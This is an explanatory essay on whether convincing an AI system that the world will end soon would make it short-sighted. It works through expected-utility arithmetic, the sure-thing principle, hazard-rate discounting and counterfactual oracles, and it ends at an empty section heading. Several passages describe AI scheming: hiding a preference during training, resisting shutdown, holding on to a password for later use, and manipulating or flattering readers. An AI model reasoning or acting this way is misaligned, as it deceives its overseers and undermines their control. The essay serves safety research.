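# Why an expected-utility agent that is nearly certain the world will end soon still plans for the long term

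## Short-sighted AI and the idea of using a doomsday belief to get it

In AI safety research, myopia means caring only about what happens within a short period. A myopic system can be very capable and plan cleverly within that period, but it ignores any consequences after it. Many researchers consider myopia useful in a powerful AI system, because much of the harm they fear from such systems involves giving something up now to gain influence later.

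Most proposals for obtaining myopia try to shape what the system cares about. Another idea is to change what it believes, on the theory that a system convinced the world will end soon should see no point in planning for later. Whether this would work is mainly a question of decision theory, the study of rational choice. The answer depends on how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, should treat a future that it considers possible but very unlikely.

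### Credence, expected utility and horizon

Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to plant an apple tree in a rented garden. The money and the weekend of digging amount to a loss of 10 units of utility, a measure of how much an agent values an outcome. In three years the tree will bear fruit worth 40 units, but the landlord may sell the house before then. The tenant's credence in still living there, meaning the probability the tenant gives to it, is one half. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-half chance of 40 is worth 20, and the loss of 10 is certain, so planting is better than not planting by 10 units.

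Time affects the agent's decision through a discount factor and a horizon. The discount factor, b, is the number by which an agent multiplies an outcome's value for each period of delay, because it cares less about later outcomes. If the tenant's b is 0.9 a year, fruit three years away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of its full value. The expected benefit falls from 20 to about 14.6, and the tree is still worth planting. The horizon is the last date whose outcomes the agent counts. A tenant with a two-year horizon does not plant, however good the apples, because the tenant counts the burden of planting but none of the fruit.

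The same arithmetic applies to machines. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines the expected utility of an agent that receives a reward R at each time step as the expected value of R₀ + bR₁ + b²R₂ and so on, with b above 0 and at most 1. If the sum never ends, b generally has to be below 1 for the total to be finite. The closer b is to 1, the more weight the future gets. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1/(1 − b) in total, which is 10 when b is 0.9 and 100 when b is 0.99. If b is 0, which Holtman's range excludes, only the present step counts.

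### Two meanings of myopia

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives rewards, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. This training is divided into episodes, and the actions within an episode share a reward. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* (2023) defines a myopic model as one that cares only about what happens in the current training episode. Its running example is an imaginary stamp collector that is rewarded each evening for the stamps it gathered that day. If the collector is myopic in this sense, it may well write to dealers in the morning to get stamps by the afternoon, but it does not care about tomorrow's stamps.

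*Open Problems with Myopia*, another forum post, describes a stricter kind called time-limited myopia, in which the agent gives no weight to later time steps. (The post uses the term "discount rate of zero", which in economics would mean no discounting, so it has to be read as a discount *factor* of 0.) A stamp collector with this kind of myopia would not write to the dealers unless the writing itself brought a reward.

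How safe an AI is when it cares only about the current episode depends on how long that episode lasts. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the concern that an AI might treat its whole working life after release as one episode, so that seizing control could be a good way to score well before the episode ends. An AI that cared only about the credit for a single action would probably be safer, since almost no AI could take over the world in one action. Caring only about that credit is still not quite the same as having a discount factor of 0, because the credit for an action can include rewards that arrive later in the episode.

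### Why researchers have wanted it

The central safety argument for short-sighted AI concerns deception. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and puts its probability at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model that developers train by standard methods on long real-world tasks. To scheme, an AI must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about consequences after the episode ends, and believe that behaving well now will serve those later concerns. An AI that doesn't care what happens after the episode has no reason to scheme, however well it understands its situation.

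*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it, while a far-sighted agent gives up the point now to avoid losing ten later. Safety researchers hope for the agent that presses it, even though refraining looks prudent, because a deceptive AI makes the same trade when it sacrifices reward now for reward later. An agent that never makes that trade has no reason to behave well today in order to gain influence tomorrow.

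An AI that gives more weight to the future also has more reason to resist shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI with misaligned goals, a discount factor of about 0.99 and a 1% chance per time step that humans switch it off, and derives a strong incentive for the AI to eliminate that threat. If the AI receives a steady reward of 1 per step and no reward after shutdown, the risk cuts the value of its future from 100 to about 50. An agent with a discount factor of 0 values only the current step, so it loses nothing from the risk of later shutdown. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that myopic agents seem more likely to give up a kind of power once they have finished using it, whereas non-myopic agents are more likely to want to keep it for a very long time.

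Short-sightedness also has more practical advantages. Holtman points out that an agent planning only a fixed number of steps ahead will never put effort into new capabilities that would only be useful after that point, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future do no immediate harm. In an open conflict, its opponents could exploit its disregard for anything beyond its planning horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI helping to plan a new city wants every neighbourhood to have the layout it considers best, so it fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints. A system with no interest in the finished city would gain nothing from this deception.

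Myopia has drawbacks, however. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes agents that maximise only the reward of the present time step, and notes that the user must then work out which early actions deserve credit for later results. The user also has to guard against bad long-term consequences, and the agent has less room for ingenuity. *MONA* (2025) aims to reduce these drawbacks. The agent still optimises one step at a time, but its reward includes the approval of an overseer who looks further ahead, so the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than the agent's pursuit of distant rewards.

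### Changing values and changing beliefs

All of these designs aim for an agent that gives no weight to later outcomes, but training an agent on short-term rewards does not guarantee that it will care only about the short term. *Non-myopia stories* collects several ways in which the stamp collector could come to care about tomorrow even though its rewards stop each evening. One is that training may favour simple goals, and "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". Another is selection over longer periods. For example, developers might run a hundred collectors side by side, adjust each one every ten days, and replace the worst fifty with copies of the best every fifty days. The copying favours collectors that invest for the long run. The post cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an outer loop of this kind sometimes produced non-myopic learners.

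The most awkward case is a collector that has come to want only blue stamps. While it cares only about today, it passes up other colours and scores badly. If it came to care about blue stamps indefinitely, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training, so that training didn't change its preference, and then to go back to collecting only blue. Since this would earn more reward, training could push the collector towards caring about the long term.

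This is part of the appeal of a second route, which leaves the agent's values as they are and changes what it believes about how long the world, or its own influence, will last. In the garden, a landlord who dislikes trees could try to raise tenants who care nothing for next year, or could tell the present tenant that the house is almost certain to be sold. A tenant who believes this firmly enough won't plant trees either. But this tenant still wants apples, remembers how unsure landlords can be, and will start planting on learning that the buyer has pulled out, while a tenant who doesn't care about next year won't plant whatever the news.

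A change in beliefs can change an agent's choices without changing its values. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a variant of the button in which pressing still earns 1 point, but makes every agent at a time step later than 1,000 lose 10. An agent that cares only about its own step and knows it is at step 5 presses. An equally selfish and short-sighted agent that is unsure of its step, and gives more than a 10% probability to being past step 1,000, refrains, because a 10% chance of losing 10 points already cancels a certain gain of 1.

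### The proposal and the objection

Applied to the end of the world, the second route is to train a capable system in the usual way, with whatever goals that produces, and also make it believe with near certainty that the world will end on some date soon. Developers do not need to know the system's goals. Whether it wants blue stamps or a city of identical neighbourhoods, it needs a world to have them in, so a single false belief should remove the value of every long-term plan. The system keeps its skills and its reasons to do any task whose results arrive before the date. Factual beliefs may also be easier to change than goals. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a language model often, though not always, comes to genuinely believe a claim after being trained on generated documents that treat it as true.

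A milder version would have the AI expect only its own end. *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* proposes something close to this for a different purpose. Developers would tell an AI that they will soon delete its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and watch whether it tries to escape or bargain. The paper considers the objection that a scheming AI might accept deletion in order to help future AIs that resemble it. This is also a reason to doubt that the milder version would make an AI short-sighted. An agent that cares about the state of the world can have a stake in years it will not live to see, as people do when they write wills. The doomsday version is stronger because the AI would expect there to be no later years to care about.

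Other writers have proposed controlling AI through beliefs that do not involve a short horizon. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposed "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI systems in which an all-seeing optimiser may end our simulated world if they harm humanity. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, had earlier discussed convincing an AI that it lives in a simulation whose operators will switch it off for misbehaving, which would be like making it believe in an off-switch that it cannot block. Casper expected this belief to weaken over time if the operators never showed themselves.

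The objection to the doomsday proposal is that an agent that maximises expected utility still has long-term value at stake if it gives survival any chance at all. That value lies in the surviving worlds, the futures in which the predicted end does not happen. In the other futures, nothing it does can matter after the end, so it bases its long-term plans on the surviving worlds alone. It keeps making those plans unless they require too great a sacrifice in the meantime.

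Casper relays a similar reply to the simulation idea. Suppose an AI values every additional paperclip equally, without limit, and is fairly sure that it is in a simulation. It may still act as though the world were real, because it could make enough paperclips in a real world to outweigh the low probability that it is in one. If the value of paperclips instead levels off towards a ceiling, a real world has less extra to offer, and the AI has more reason to cooperate with the operators it believes are running the simulation.

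## Why a small chance of survival is enough

The objection rests on a short calculation. Suppose an agent expects the world to end on a particular date but has some credence p, the survival probability, that it will continue. Any action a that the agent could take has a value before the date, N(a), and a value after it, V(a). The agent gets N(a) in either case, but it gets V(a) only if the world survives. So with probability 1 − p the action is worth N(a), and with probability p it is worth N(a) + V(a). Its expected utility is

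(1 − p) × N(a) + p × (N(a) + V(a)) = N(a) + p × V(a)

The doomsday belief leaves near-term value alone and multiplies all long-term value by p. (A single multiplier is enough because the predicted end has a single date. If the end could come in any year, later years would lose more of their weight than earlier ones.)

An agent choosing between two actions needs only the difference in their expected utilities. Suppose the long-term action yields s fewer units of utility than the other before the date (the near-term stake), but L more units after it if the world continues (the long-term stake). If the world continues with probability p, the long-term action is better by pL − s. Developers who give an agent a doomsday belief lower p but leave L and s unchanged, so the effect of the belief depends on how large L is relative to s.

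### An agent that cares only about the long term

Suppose an AI cares only about how many stamps exist in a hundred years. Anything it does before the predicted end is for the sake of what comes after, so its near-term stake is zero. The difference in expected utility between any two actions is then pL, the probability of survival times the difference in their value if the world survives. A small p shrinks this difference, but as long as p is above zero, it doesn't change which action is better. If the AI has three plans worth 10, 50 and 200 in a surviving world, then at p = 0.001 their expected utilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The third plan is still the best, and still four times as good as the second, so the AI chooses the same plan it would choose if it were certain of survival.

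Being certain of survival is different from never having heard that the world will end. An agent that expects an asteroid to destroy everything next month will plan for the worlds in which the asteroid doesn't, and those are mostly worlds in which the astronomers miscalculated or somebody lied to the agent. It may sensibly prepare for a future with less reliable astronomers, or more dishonest people, than it would have expected if it hadn't heard about the asteroid.

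The same conclusion follows from the sure-thing principle, which doesn't require multiplying probabilities by utilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage's fuller statement requires a definite preference in only one of the two cases. If you would prefer one act on learning that an event had happened, and would not prefer the other act on learning that it hadn't, you should prefer the first act now, provided you do not regard the event as "virtually impossible".

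In the stamp collector's case, the event is the survival of the world. If the world ends, all of the AI's plans lead to the same result, so it has no preference between them. If the world survives, the AI prefers the third plan, so it should prefer it now. The AI doesn't need an exact figure for p to reason this way.

Under one of Savage's postulates, when two acts have the same result outside some event, that shared result doesn't affect which act is preferable. The end of the world is equally terrible under every long-term plan, so however terrible the agent thinks it would be, that gives it no reason to change its plan. Savage also considers a person who will find out whether the event has happened before having to act. If they decide in advance what to do if it has happened, they should make the same choice they would make on finding out that it had. For example, a doomsday believer who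 writes instructions for the morning after the predicted end, in case the world survives, should write what they would want to do on that morning.

The argument would fail if survival were virtually impossible, an exception Savage himself makes. He calls an event null if the consequences of an agent's acts in that event are irrelevant to all its decisions. If survival were null in this sense, the AI would have no reason to prefer any long-term plan. But for an agent that maximises expected utility, an event is not null just because the agent's credence in it is 0.001, or even one in a billion.

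### When the present competes with the future

Savage remarked that the sure-thing principle seldom settles a decision, and it cannot settle one in which the long-term action requires a sacrifice. The agent would rather have made the sacrifice if the world survives, but not if it ends. The agent therefore has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities, so p matters after all.

The long-term action has higher expected utility when pL > s, or equivalently when p exceeds the threshold credence, s/L. If the action means giving up 1 unit now for 1,000,000 units in a surviving world, the threshold is one in a million.

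| Credence in the end | Survival probability | Expected long-term gain | Cost now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 500,000 | 1 | Long-term action |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | Long-term action |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 100 | 1 | Long-term action |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 99.99999% | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 1 | Near-term action |

An agent that is 99.99% sure the world will end soon still takes a long-term action that requires giving up 1 unit, because it expects to gain 100. We would ordinarily call this agent certain, but it makes the same choice as an agent that has never heard of the end. If the probability of survival drops to one in ten million, the expected gain falls to 0.1 and the agent no longer takes the action.

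When less is at stake in the future, a doomsday belief can make an agent short-sighted even if it falls well short of certainty. A tenant who gives up 10 units to plant an apple tree, and gets 40 back if they stay, should plant only if the chance of staying is above one in four. If a button gives 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next, an agent should press it only if the chance of a next episode is below one in ten, so an agent that is 95% sure there will be no next episode presses it.

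The AI systems that safety researchers worry about most may have a lot to gain. Suppose the blue-stamp collector gives up 1,000 blue stamps by hiding its preference during training, and expects to collect 10 million after its release. Its threshold is then one in ten thousand. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly notes that a deceptive AI's chance of deployment may be small while the benefit it expects from deployment is vast.

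Some long-term actions require no short-term sacrifice. An AI might have two equally good ways to finish a task, one of which leaves it with a password that could be useful next year. Here s is zero, so the threshold is zero, and the AI keeps the password at any positive survival probability. If keeping it also makes today's work slightly easier, the AI would keep it even if it were certain the world was ending. A doomsday belief therefore does least to prevent the long-term actions that require the least sacrifice. Some of these, such as keeping a password or staying quiet about a preference, are actions that developers would particularly like to prevent.

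### Dividing effort between now and later

Agents can often divide their time or money between the present and the future. The future's share then shrinks gradually as p falls.

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort. It spends a share x on the future and the remaining 1 − x on the present. Let value be logarithmic in both periods, which means that every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value and the first bit of effort matters far more than the last. Let K be the weight of the future relative to the present. The agent then maximises

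ln(1 − x) + pK × ln(x)

At the best division, moving a tiny amount of effort from the present to the future gains exactly as much as it loses. This happens when pK/x = 1/(1 − x), and solving for x gives

x = pK / (1 + pK)

If K is 1,000, an agent that is certain of survival gives 99.9% of its effort to the future. At p = 0.01, the share is still about 91%. It falls to half at p = 0.001, where pK is exactly 1, and to about 9% at p = 0.0001. Going from certainty of survival to 99% confidence that the world will end therefore lowers the share by less than 10 percentage points.

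The formula always gives the future some share of the effort, partly because it uses a logarithm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so putting no effort into the future would be infinitely bad in any surviving world. Suppose instead that one unit of earlier effort is already in place in each period, so that the two values are ln(2 − x) and K × ln(1 + x). With K at 1,000, the agent still splits its effort equally at p = 0.001. But the first bit of effort moved from the present to the future now loses half a unit of value per unit moved and gains an expected pK. The future therefore gets nothing if pK is one half or less, which with K at 1,000 means a survival probability of 0.0005 or less. Whether an extremely pessimistic agent does a little for the future or nothing depends on how much difference the first bit of effort would make there.

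### What the argument assumes

The calculation applies to an agent that maximises expected utility, and it isn't obvious that a real AI system does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the standard reason for expecting it to, a family of "coherence theorems" that derive utility maximisation from axioms about preferences. It also describes a serious drawback, which is that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power. A real agent has to work out what it should do in a surviving world, and this takes effort away from its near-term goals even if the resulting action doesn't. An agent that gives survival one chance in a million may reasonably never think about it.

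*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) suggests that expected utility may be too strict a model of how a language model's beliefs affect its actions. One alternative it covers is an agent that balances expected utility against staying close to its default behavior, much as developers often train language models to earn reward without drifting too far from an earlier version. For this agent, p does not cancel, even when the long-term action requires giving up nothing.

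Suppose that by default the agent takes the near-term action a thousand times as often as the long-term one. If it maximises expected utility minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of departure from its default, it multiplies the odds of the long-term action by e^(pL − s). If L is 10 and s is zero, certainty of survival multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so the agent nearly always takes the long-term action. At p = 0.001 the odds are multiplied by only 1.01, so its behaviour barely changes from the default. A doomsday belief would therefore lead this agent to take the near-term action almost every time, at least until L reached several thousand.

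People often depart from expected utility too. One example starts with a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million. Dividing both probabilities by 100 gives a choice between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. An expected-utility maximiser must choose the same prize both times, because the division scales both expected utilities equally. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* reports that most people typically take the certain 100 million in the first case but go for the 500 million in the second. If an AI shared this habit, a low survival probability would push it towards more ambitious and riskier long-term plans instead of making it short-sighted.

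The argument also assumes that the agent's actions can't affect how much value there is after the predicted end. That value needn't be zero, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is best. But an AI may care about things that outlast the "end of the world". If it wants paperclips to exist whether or not anybody is there to see them, they would still have value to it after a plague killed all humans. Its long-term plans could then succeed whether or not humans survived, so believing that the end is near would do even less to make it short-sighted.

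The agent's actions must also not change p. Pearl, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explains this with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In this version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would help the Democratic candidate, who would be a disaster for the city. Buying might be a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible deal before it. Pearl points out that the principle requires an act's expected utility to be a weighted average over the two cases, with the same weights for both acts, so it fails if the acts change the weights. An agent that believes it could help prevent the end must therefore add to pL − s the value of any increase in p, which is that increase multiplied by the value of the entire surviving future.

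Finally, the agent has to think that it can affect the surviving worlds. If it expects its developers to delete it and undo all its work in all of them, L is zero and it has no reason to plan for the long term at any p. L is an average over all surviving worlds, so if the agent in the table came to think that it would have influence in only one in a thousand of them, its long-term stake would fall from 1,000,000 to 1,000. Its threshold would rise to one in a thousand, and at 99.99% certainty of the end it would give up the long-term action. Developers could therefore weaken an AI's long-term planning by convincing it that it will have little influence later, as well as by convincing it that the world will end soon.

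### Using the same property on purpose

Some safety researchers have tried to exploit the cancellation of p. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. A very capable oracle might choose its answers to manipulate its readers, perhaps into releasing it. To address this risk, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle. Each time the oracle answers a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody sees the answer. An automated system then waits to find out the truth and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

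The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the reward it expects if an erasure happens. That probability multiplies the value of every answer equally, so it cannot affect which answer is best. Even if erasures happen only once in a thousand questions, the oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read its answer. Manipulating a reader gains it nothing, because it gets no reward when its answer is read. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, reach the same result using a diagram of what influences what. The actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

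Erasure, though unlikely, determines everything this oracle does, just as survival does for the doomsday believer. The designers make the other cases cancel exactly by fixing the reward at zero in all of them, so that nothing competes with accuracy. Even a small reward in those cases can change the oracle's answers. Suppose erasures have a probability of 0.001 and the oracle also gains 0.01 points whenever a reader likes its answer. A flattering answer that loses a full point of accuracy lowers its expected reward for accuracy by 0.001 but adds almost 0.01 in expected reward from readers, so the oracle flatters.

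Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies made profits of 0 to 25 when nobody saw the predictions. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6, and only a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when they were public.

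This experiment is weak evidence about agents that reason about unlikely events, because the network never assigned a probability to erasure. It learned only from erased cases, so it predicted what happens in them. One forum post's title describes the design as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The proof that p cancels applies to any agent that maximises this reward, but it doesn't show that training produces such an agent.

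The design also has a drawback for its users, who get answers about a world they don't live in. *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, acknowledges this and suggests choosing questions for which a world where nobody reads the answer is still informative. For example, a funder could promise to finance two randomly chosen research teams for a year if an erasure occurs, and then ask the oracle which team would do best. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking how likely an event is on the assumption that nobody learns the answer, since anyone who reads the answer knows the assumption is false. Heitzig proposes that the oracle account for the effect of its answer and report a set of probabilities when more than one would be self-fulfilling.

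The same method works for events other than erasure. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove that an agent which gets a fixed reward whenever some event happens will behave as if it believes the event is impossible, so long as it can't influence the event's probability. They call this "effective disbelief". For example, if an agent's reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet wouldn't reduce its reward.

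Their main example is a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later earns rewards by selling drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks 1% of the guests. With an ordinary reward, the robot gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. If its reward counts only when a human has checked the guest, it gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough, even though it knows that 99% will go unchecked. By the same theorem, an agent for which every action is equally worthless if the world ends will act as if the world will continue, however strongly it believes otherwise.

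*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes a case in which this kind of behaviour becomes unpredictable. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. Alice may be highly confident that Bob is on, but she still calculates her coordinate correctly, because she has something to gain only in worlds where Bob is off. If Alice and Bob are instead robots that can walk around and see each other, Alice has to act as if Bob were off even while she watches him work. Nobody can predict what she will do, because she has to come up with complicated explanations of what she sees.

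*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns of the extreme version of this difficulty, in which a question assumes something that flatly contradicts an AI's training data and any answer could seem valid. A doomsday believer could be in a similar position as the date approaches. While the asteroid is a dot in the telescope, the surviving worlds are mostly ordinary ones in which somebody made a mistake about its orbit. Once it fills the sky, the agent can plan only for worlds in which what it sees is wrong, and its plans for those worlds may look very strange in ours.

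## What a doomsday belief does to the weight of later dates

A single survival probability, p, describes an agent that expects the world to end on one particular date. An agent might instead believe that the end could come on any day, which makes the world less likely to last until a distant payoff than a near one. Even if both beliefs imply the same chance of surviving next week, they can affect long-term plans very differently. Economists worked out most of the relevant mathematics while studying how people plan without knowing how long they will live.

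### Why the chance of an early end acts like discounting

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, modelled a consumer who has to decide how much to spend each year without knowing when they will die. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes out what this consumer maximises, which is the expected total utility of their spending, with nothing counted after death. A year's utility therefore counts in proportion to the chance of being alive that year. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, give a simple version:

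q₁u(c₁) + q₂u(c₂) + q₃u(c₃) + …

Here u(c₁) is the utility of what the consumer spends in the first year, q₁ is the probability of living to see that year, and so on. The consumer cares about every year equally, but the q's shrink over time, so they reduce the weight of later years as a discount factor would.

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen on a bush that a flock of crows may strip first. The hazard rate is the chance that the crows arrive today, given that they haven't already come. If it is 10% every day, berries that will ripen in three days keep about 0.73 of their value, as the tenant's apples did with a discount factor of 0.9.

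Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out that an agent's choices show only the combined effect of its impatience and its doubts about survival. An agent that has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and sees no risk of the end makes the same choices as a perfectly patient agent that expects a 10% hazard every year. Their choices differ only when there is news about the danger. Halevy cites an experiment by Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards over immediate ones more often once they had more trust in the person making the promise. This is some evidence that a change in beliefs alone can make somebody act more or less patiently, which the doomsday proposal relies on.

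Barro and Friedman point out that a risk of dying gives a person no reason to spend more now if they can buy a fair annuity. Suppose they have an even chance of dying this year. A fair annuity would pay them $2 next year, if they are alive, for every $1 they put in today. The doubled payment exactly makes up for the halved chance of receiving it. But the extra dollar comes from customers who died. If the world ends for everybody or for nobody, an insurer can't offer this deal, because survivors can't be paid with dead customers' money. The chance of a shared doomsday therefore still acts as a discount.

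### A known hazard that never goes away

Suppose the hazard rate is h in every period, forever. The chance that the world lasts t more periods is then (1 − h)^t, which is exponential discounting with a discount factor of 1 − h. If every future period is worth v, the expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + v(1 − h)³ + … = v(1 − h)/h

(With v = 1 and b = 1 − h, this is the earlier total of 1/(1 − b) without the present period.)

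*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) applies this formula to human extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century. At 0.1% per century, it is worth 999 times as much. If the risk is 50% per day, the future is worth only as much as one day, and a payoff a month away keeps about a billionth of its value. An agent that believed this would be short-sighted for nearly all practical purposes, even if it cared about every date equally.

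So a doomsday belief can make an agent short-sighted, at least if the danger is high, constant and known. Thorstad makes a similar point about longtermism, the view that the best thing we can do today is to benefit people in the far future. Some critics argue that later benefits matter less simply because they come later, a claim many philosophers find hard to justify. Thorstad notes that a critic who is pessimistic enough about extinction may not need this argument, because the risk already removes most of the far future's weight.

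Later periods might also be more valuable than earlier ones. If value grows by a fraction g per period, each term of the sum is (1 + g)(1 − h) times the one before, and the total is finite only if this product is below 1. At a hazard of 20% per century, growth of 20% per century raises the value of the future from 4v to 24v, and growth of 25% makes it infinite.

Armstrong (2015), in *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, finds the same condition in a single decision. A generation can use up a resource or invest it so that the next generation gets more out of it. Someone who cares equally about both generations should invest if the probability that the next generation will exist, multiplied by the factor by which the resource grows, is above 1. With a 20% hazard, the resource has to grow by more than 25%.

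Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Growth slower than exponential always leaves the total finite. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one and the hundredth 100 times as much, a 20% hazard per century keeps the value of the future at 20v. If it grows quadratically, so that those centuries are worth 100 and 10,000 times as much, the total is still only 180v. Value would have to double every day to overcome a hazard of 50% a day.

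### A single predicted date

Many doomsday predictions name a date. If the agent sees no other danger, its survival curve stays at 1 until that date, drops to p, the probability of surviving it, and is flat from then on. Suppose the agent expects the end this December and gives survival one chance in a thousand. Year 2 and year 100 then both have a weight of 0.001. Offered 10 units in year 2 or 11 units in year 100, the agent chooses the 11 units, as it would if it had never heard the prediction. Under a hazard of 20% a year, by contrast, year 100 has about one three-billionth of the weight of year 2.

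Halevy gives a similar example about promises. Suppose some promises are good and others are worthless, and you can't tell which kind you have. Offered $100 today or $110 in a year, you may well take the $100, since the promise could be worthless. But $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven both depend on the same promise, so you have no reason to prefer the earlier payment unless you are impatient. Similarly, a doomsday date gives an agent a reason to prefer payoffs before the date to payoffs after it, but no reason to prefer one payoff after the date to another.

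How long a danger lasts can matter more than how great it is on any one day. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with another who has the same daily chance for a whole year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive that period. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should put a lot of effort into doing so. The second has about 4 chances in 10^36 and would do better to enjoy the time left.

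Predicting that the world will end on a single date is the extreme case of predicting a short period of danger. Suppose two agents both believe that the world has a 99.9% chance of ending this year. The first expects the annual risk to fall to 0.1% after that, while the second expects it to stay at 99.9%. Under Thorstad's formulas, the value of the future is one year's worth for the first agent and about a thousandth of a year's worth for the second. Developers who wanted a short-sighted AI would therefore do better to convince it that the risk will stay high for as long as the world lasts than that the world will end on a particular date.

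### When the agent is unsure of the hazard

An agent that believes in a lasting hazard will probably not know exactly how high it is, and this uncertainty greatly affects how much weight the agent gives the far future. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a known, constant hazard leads to exponential discounting. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer.

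Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, write out the calculation. Time is continuous here, so a known hazard h gives a chance e^(−ht) of surviving for a time t. The agent doesn't know h, so it averages these chances over all the hazards it considers possible. If its credences follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is exactly

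1 / (1 + kt)

Suppose the mean hazard is 0.5 a day. If the agent knew the hazard was 0.5, it would give a payoff 100 days away a weight of e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. An agent that is unsure of the hazard but has the same mean gives it a weight of 1/51, or about 2%. The expected length of the future rises from two days to infinity, because the weight, 1/(1 + kt), falls so slowly that its sum over all future dates has no limit.

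In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proved a more general result about interest rates, which has the same mathematics. If we don't know which interest rate will apply in the distant future, we should discount that future at the lowest rate we consider possible. This is because we should average the discount factors that the possible rates imply for a given date, not the rates themselves.

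The rest of the proof shows that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate at late dates. The effective rate on any date is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor for that date. Higher rates have discount factors that shrink faster. By date t, the weight of a higher rate R relative to the lowest rate r has been multiplied by e^(−(R − r)t), which approaches zero as t grows, however likely R was at the start.

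Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, illustrate this with rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, all equally likely. The effective rate starts at 2%, falls to about 1.4% after 100 years and 1.05% after 300, and keeps approaching 1%. They note that the same analysis covers somebody who is unsure of a constant hazard rate. In that case, discount factors are the right thing to average because they are the chances of surviving under each hypothesis. If the world still exists at some very late date, the hazard was probably low, so an agent planning for that date is mostly planning for worlds with a low hazard.

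The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses this point against Thorstad. It considers an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which it attributes to Stern, and Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this is at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to 0.1% and 0.01%, the average risk is 0.055%, but the expected future is about 5,500 years long, the same as if we knew the risk was 0.018%. As the post says, 0.018% is much closer to the lower estimate.

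### An agent that is 99.9% sure of a 50% daily hazard

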